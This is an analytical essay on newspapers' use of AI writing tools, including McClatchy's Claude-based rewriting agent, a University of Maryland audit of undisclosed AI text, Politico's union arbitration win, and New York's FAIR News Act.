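McClatchy's "content scaling agent" runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model. An editor gives it links to one or more published stories and chooses up to five target audiences, and it writes a new version of 200 to 1,500 words, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. It can also produce a bulleted summary, a video script, or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. For example, the Miami Herald ran a story of nearly 1,100 words on whether the supermarket chain Publix would remove the scales customers use to weigh themselves. Eight days later, it published a 212-word version in bullet points.

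Eric Nelson, a vice president of local news, told staff that journalists who embraced the tool would win and the "defiant" would fall behind. "We need more stories and we need more inventory," he said, presumably meaning more pages to sell advertising on. By that standard the tool worked, since it wrote four of the company's top five articles in April 2026. At a staff meeting that spring, executives warned reluctant journalists that their jobs would disappear if they didn't accept AI-written articles, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*. That warning is the kind of leverage Merchant describes.

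The loudest dispute was over bylines. According to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*, 31 of the 35 union members at The Sacramento Bee told managers on March 27 that they would withhold their bylines from the tool's articles, as their contract allowed. Lange, the union's vice chair, has interviewed victims of domestic violence and sexual assault, and she did not want to tell such people that their stories might end up in "a glorified chatbot".

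Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told staff that the stories belonged to the company. If a contract gave reporters no right to remove their bylines, "we're going to use their name". So the label that readers saw depended on the local union:

- The Bee named an editor and said that the story was "produced with AI assistance".
- The Miami Herald's label was "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter.
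- The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union at the time, credited "reporting by" the original reporter and mentioned AI assistance. Its staff unionised that summer and won the right to withhold their names.

Vetter said leaving reporters' names off played down the "blood, sweat and tears" in their work. Nelson's more commercial reason was that names show "authority" to Google. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman worried that if they refused, they would fall behind in the page views managers track, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). Several of the unions also filed formal complaints that McClatchy had introduced the tool without the notice their contracts required.

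In a policy published on the site of its Fort Worth paper, the Star-Telegram, McClatchy promised "a clear notice at the beginning" of any story that AI had substantially affected. But in April the tool stopped automatically adding an AI notice to its Google explainers, and reporters had to add one themselves. The company also removed its AI guidelines from the Herald's website that month. Vetter said that stories reporters had "substantially" reworked might not need a label.

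McClatchy told journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", but in April the tool mixed up the experiences of different women in a Bee article about sexual assault allegations against the congressman Eric Swalwell. Reporters who had worked on the original story checked the new version and missed the mistake. The Bee removed the sentence but published no correction, which Columbia Journalism Review called an apparent violation of company policy. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, said an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. The tool's evening roundups also got days of the week wrong.

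### How much newspaper text is AI-written?

The best measurement comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, an audit led by researchers at the University of Maryland. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

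AI use was very uneven. Papers with a print circulation below 100,000 had a rate of 9.3%, compared with 1.7% for larger ones. Half of the smaller papers had rates under 3%, but a minority of heavy users pulled up the average. Two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, were above 15%, while Hearst was below 1%. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic.

Russell and colleagues then looked for disclosure of AI use in 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found it in seven. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. They also checked 100 AI-generated and 100 human-written articles by hand, and found at least one false or invented claim in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones. One article said 52% of adult women in the United States were on Medicaid, the public health insurance program, when the true figure was 19%.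 Another, about a newspaper's own history, said the paper printed five days a week, when it printed two.

Two of the audit's authors work for Pangram's maker, which has an obvious interest in the detector appearing accurate. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the main result. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 articles in the main sample, where it flagged about 17,000. A bigger uncertainty is what counts as AI use. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, a rival detector, GPTZero, classified 108 as human-written. Pangram's "mixed" label can also apply both to a story in which AI polished two paragraphs and to one in which it wrote half the text. The sample also leaves out papers without a working news feed, which were most of the 6,175 on the team's original list.

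AI may not account for all of the gap between 41% and 5%. A newspaper with no spare editor is probably more likely to use AI and also more likely to miss mistakes, whether AI or a person made them. But thin staffing is unlikely to explain all of an eightfold difference.

A later estimate using the detector Originality.ai suggested that AI may have generated as much as 20% of recent articles at McClatchy papers. Abu-Fadel repeats a warning that such tools are imprecise, and McClatchy is known for heavy AI use, so the estimate doesn't show that the national rate has doubled.

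### Are the models of 2026 good enough?

The audit is more than a year old and language models have improved much since, so its 41% may be too high for articles newspapers publish now. The known mistakes of 2026 are mostly about who said what. For example, a quotation from the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, in a New York Times story on Canadian politics was really an AI summary of his views. Such errors are harder to spot than CNET's bad arithmetic because an editor can only find them by checking the source.

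Nobody outside McClatchy knows how many articles its tool has published, so the handful of known errors can't be turned into an error rate. The tool may well make fewer mistakes per article than a tired person would. But the paper has a second article to check for every story the tool repackages, and the Swalwell case shows that checking by the original reporters can fail.

Some of the complaints have little to do with accuracy. A Centre Daily Times reporter wrote about renovations at the Pennsylvania Military Museum and made clear that it would not reopen until the following year. For people searching for things to do on Memorial Day weekend, the tool later turned this into an article saying that the museum was still closed. The article was accurate, and a better model would have written it more gracefully, but readers would have learned no more from it. No rewriting tool can help much in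 Tacoma either, where McClatchy no longer has a reporter assigned to cover city hall, the county government or the schools.

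## What does Merchant think journalists should do about it?

Merchant thinks journalists should use union contracts and legislation to limit what managers can do with AI. In *The struggle over AI in journalism is escalating*, a July 2025 issue of his newsletter, he praised the "pioneering work" under way in both areas and discussed a union contract at the political news site Politico and a bill in New York State. Politico's union has since won its case, and the company has agreed to shut down two AI tools. The bill has passed the legislature, but without most of its original protections for journalists.

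Publishers' own AI policies are a weak substitute for either, because the managers who write them can also change them. In an interview for the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss said that newsrooms "can change them at will, and they're not enforceable". McClatchy, for example, took its guidelines off the Miami Herald's website.

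### The Politico case

Politico belongs to the German publisher Axel Springer. Its journalists, and those of its energy and environment publication E&E News, have a union called the PEN Guild. Their first union contract, a binding agreement between the employer and the union, was one of the first in the media industry with AI rules that a union could enforce, according to the NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). It required Politico to do three things:

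- give staff 60 days' notice before introducing an AI product
- hold the product to the same editorial guidelines as human journalists
- have people oversee it.

Merchant listed these terms in *Journalists win a key battle over AI in the newsroom*, published in Blood in the Machine in December 2025. He wrote that Politico had introduced two AI products without consulting the newsroom. During the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, a feature called Live Summaries automatically published AI-generated headlines and snippets at the top of the homepage, and it made obvious errors both times.

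The other product was the Capitol AI Report-Builder, which generated policy reports for subscribers to the premium service Politico Pro. Merchant wrote that the reports were full of factual errors and misrepresented the work of Politico's journalists. The tool also mixed up politicians, according to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. The reports carried Politico's brand but no editor reviewed them, so a subscriber who spotted a mistake might well have blamed the reporter whose article the tool had garbled.

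Politico's management refused to admit wrongdoing, Merchant wrote, and the union took the company to arbitration, where a neutral person decides whether someone has broken a contract. The hearing took place on July 11, 2025. Roush (2025) reported in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* that Arianna Skibell, who handles contract enforcement for the union, called the hearing "one of the first major tests of enforceable AI protections in a newsroom".

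The union announced its victory on December 1. The arbitrator had found that Politico broke the contract with both products by failing to give notice, bargain or provide human oversight, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). In a passage Merchant quoted, the arbitrator wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if the goal was speed, with accuracy and accountability sacrificed to get it, but that it fell short if they were the baseline.

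Merchant called the ruling a major victory and attributed it to the contract. He wrote that Politico's journalists had a "clearcut legal mechanism for fighting back", which many newsrooms lack. This seems right, since Gizmodo's journalists also objected to error-filled AI-written articles, but their company carried on and called the trial a success.

But the ruling did not bar Politico from using AI. If the company had given 60 days' notice, bargained with the union and paid an editor to check the output, it could probably have launched both products. Better models would have made fewer mistakes, but the company would still have broken the contract by launching the products without notice.

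Enforcement was also slow. The ruling came 15 months after the convention, long after the Live Summaries had done their damage. The certification company AI CERTs reports that the arbitrator ordered two months of bargaining. NABET-CWA, another media union, reports in *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO* that in 2026, after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to bring back Live Summaries. So the union eventually got rid of both tools, which is more than the notice clause required.

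The risk of losing readers to competitors during a 60-day wait before launch is a poor excuse for Live Summaries. Parties announce the dates of their conventions long in advance, so Politico could have told the union in June and launched in August. The wait could do real harm to a small company with one good idea.

### What other contracts protect

The Politico contract gives journalists a say in how their employer uses AI, but requiring the employer to give notice and bargain doesn't stop it from laying people off. It can warn the union about a new tool, listen to its objections without agreeing to them, have an editor check the output, and still decide two months later that it needs fewer writers.

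A contract at ABC News deals with this more directly by barring layoffs caused by AI, but the cause of a layoff is hard to prove. Suppose a newsroom loses 10% of its advertising in the same year that it buys software that does the work of one writer. It lays off one writer and says it ran out of money. To win, the union has to convince an arbitrator that the writer would have kept the job without the software, and the company holds the financial records. The word "directly" in The Sacramento Bee's contract makes the cause even harder to prove.

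Such a clause also gives employers a reason to keep quiet about AI and to blame falling revenue for cuts that AI made possible. It should still deter the most blatant substitutions, like G/O Media's at Gizmodo's Spanish-language site.

Other clauses, like the one The Sacramento Bee's reporters used to withhold their bylines, protect reporters' reputations and relationships with sources but don't stop the rewritten story from running.

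All of this depends on what the employer will agree to. In contract talks with the union, McClatchy declined to set a policy on correcting AI errors, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Karlee Van De Venter, a union steward at the company's Tri-City Herald in Washington State, said the staff were not asking McClatchy to give up AI, though some would have liked to ask for that. "What we're asking for is possible," she said. If negotiations fail, union members can strike, as those at the investigative nonprofit ProPublica did in 2026. But strikers lose pay, and a publisher with software that repackages old stories may find a short strike easier to withstand.

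The NewsGuild is trying to get AI clauses into more newsrooms' contracts. It started a national campaign called "News, Not Slop" in the same week as the Politico ruling, according to Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*. The campaign's principles for ethical AI in journalism bind a publisher only once a union gets them into a contract. Schleuss says the union will keep pressing for them in negotiations.

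Union contracts can't do much for many of the people Merchant writes about. American labour law gives freelancers no right to bargain collectively, and the copywriters in *AI Killed My Job* and the badly paid writers on Sports Illustrated's team sites mostly weren't the kind of staff newsroom unions represent. A contract also can't keep a newspaper solvent, and union membership did not protect the journalists McClatchy laid off in September 2026.

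### The New York bill

A law could cover every newsroom, with or without a union. In *The struggle over AI in journalism is escalating*, published in his newsletter Blood in the Machine, Merchant wrote that a new bill in New York "might actually have the teeth necessary" to push back on executives who want to automate journalism. State senator Patricia Fahy introduced the bill on July 7, 2025, eleven days before the piece came out.

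The bill was ambitious. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), it would have required the following:

- Employers had to tell journalists when and how they used generative AI to create content.
- Any content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI needed a conspicuous label, unless it was eligible for copyright.
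- A person with the power to reject or change AI-generated content had to review it before publication.
- Employers needed journalists' consent to train AI on their work, had to give them a chance to bargain over payment, and could not punish anyone who refused.
- The use of generative AI could not lead to layoffs, shorter hours or lower pay, or to the "transfer of existing duties" from employees.

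The bill's opening section describes an urgent need to stop news companies from using AI in ways that harm the public and news workers, which is very close to Merchant's complaint. The bill also covered almost anyone who publishes news that New Yorkers can read, including newsletters like his.

The bill's protection for jobs was probably too broad. Read literally, the last rule would stop a newspaper from using AI to transcribe interviews if an assistant used to type them up, even if the assistant moved to a better job at the same paper. Transcription is one of the uses of AI that journalists like most. The original bill also named no penalty and assigned no official to enforce it, so it was weaker than Merchant hoped.

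The legislature passed a much narrower version in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly (Whittaker, 2026, *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature*). The Ethics and Journalism Initiative notes that this version deals only with labels. It drops the rules on telling staff, human review, and source protection, as well as the limits on replacing journalists. It adds enforcement by the state's attorney general, who could seek a court order against a publisher, or fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08451* (2025) and other summaries. Susan DeCarava, who leads the NewsGuild of New York, called the bill "an important first step" (NewsGuild of New York, 2026).

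The labels would address a problem, since the University of Maryland-led audit found that newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. The fines also look large compared with what a cheap article earns. If advertising brings in $10 per thousand views, an article needs 100,000 views to pay for a $1,000 fine, and Gizmodo's Star Wars list drew about 12,000 in its first few days. Adding a label costs almost nothing, so most publishers would presumably comply if they thought they might get caught.

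However, the copyright exemption could let many AI-written articles through. In *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, Calvert (2026) explains that American law gives no copyright to a work generated entirely by AI, but a larger work that includes AI-generated passages can still qualify. CNET, whose AI disclosure was easy to miss, could have argued that its explainers didn't need a label because editors had worked on them. Gizmodo's Star Wars list would probably have needed one because it ran without any editor's input, even though its byline already said "Gizmodo Bot".

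### Objections to the bill

Press-freedom groups object that the state would be telling newspapers what to print. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the bill makes a news organisation "label content in a manner that adopts the government's preferred messaging". States can require disclosures in advertisements more easily, because the First Amendment protects commercial speech less than journalism. Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. The state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is narrowly tailored to it. Calvert cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

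A second complaint is that the meaning of "substantially" is unclear. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University who sympathizes with the bill's aims, asked whether it would cover using AI to polish grammar or do research. Fahy said in the Senate debate that spell checkers don't count, but that leaves most of the difficult cases open. If a reporter writes 600 words of notes and a model turns them into a 500-word article, as can happen at The Plain Dealer, it is unclear whether AI or the reporter substantially composed it. The copyright exemption narrows the problem by exempting any article with enough human authorship, but how much is enough is also unclear.

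I find the objection about enforcement the most serious. Readers usually can't tell whether AI wrote an article, and detectors make mistakes, so the attorney general would have to find out how a newsroom produced it. That could mean asking for drafts, notes and chat logs. Calvert quotes Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, complaining that the bill lets the attorney general investigate "how news stories are gathered and reported". The free-speech group FIRE warned that this could discourage critical coverage of the officials who enforce the law.

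The Politico contract avoids this problem. The journalists already knew how their employer was using AI, and they complained to an arbitrator under rules their employer had accepted, so no government official had to examine anyone's notes. Rottman, too, prefers policies that stop the state from interfering with unions' negotiations over AI. This is a good argument for Merchant's first remedy over his second, at least where journalists have a union.

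Supporters of the bill reply that the alternative is to trust publishers. Fahy also told the Senate that, soon after she introduced the bill, a website published an AI-generated story saying it had already passed. The website named no directors and gave no source. Her bill would probably not fix this kind of harm, because the attorney general would struggle to fine a publisher she could not identify. Established newspapers would be much easier to find. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the burden would fall hardest on the smallest outlets, which have the least money for lawyers. The Maryland-led audit found that smaller papers use AI the most, so exempting them would defeat much of the bill's purpose.

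Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026 to sign or veto the bill. Whittaker thought in June that she would probably sign, because she had already approved a law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. Her more recent record is less encouraging for the unions, since in November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that it covered artistic work as well as factual claims and might be unconstitutional. The objection about art applies less to the news bill, but the constitutional one is stronger because the bill regulates the press. She could also sign it in return for a promise from lawmakers to amend it next year, as she did with at least five other bills in November (Clark, 2026, *Full list*).
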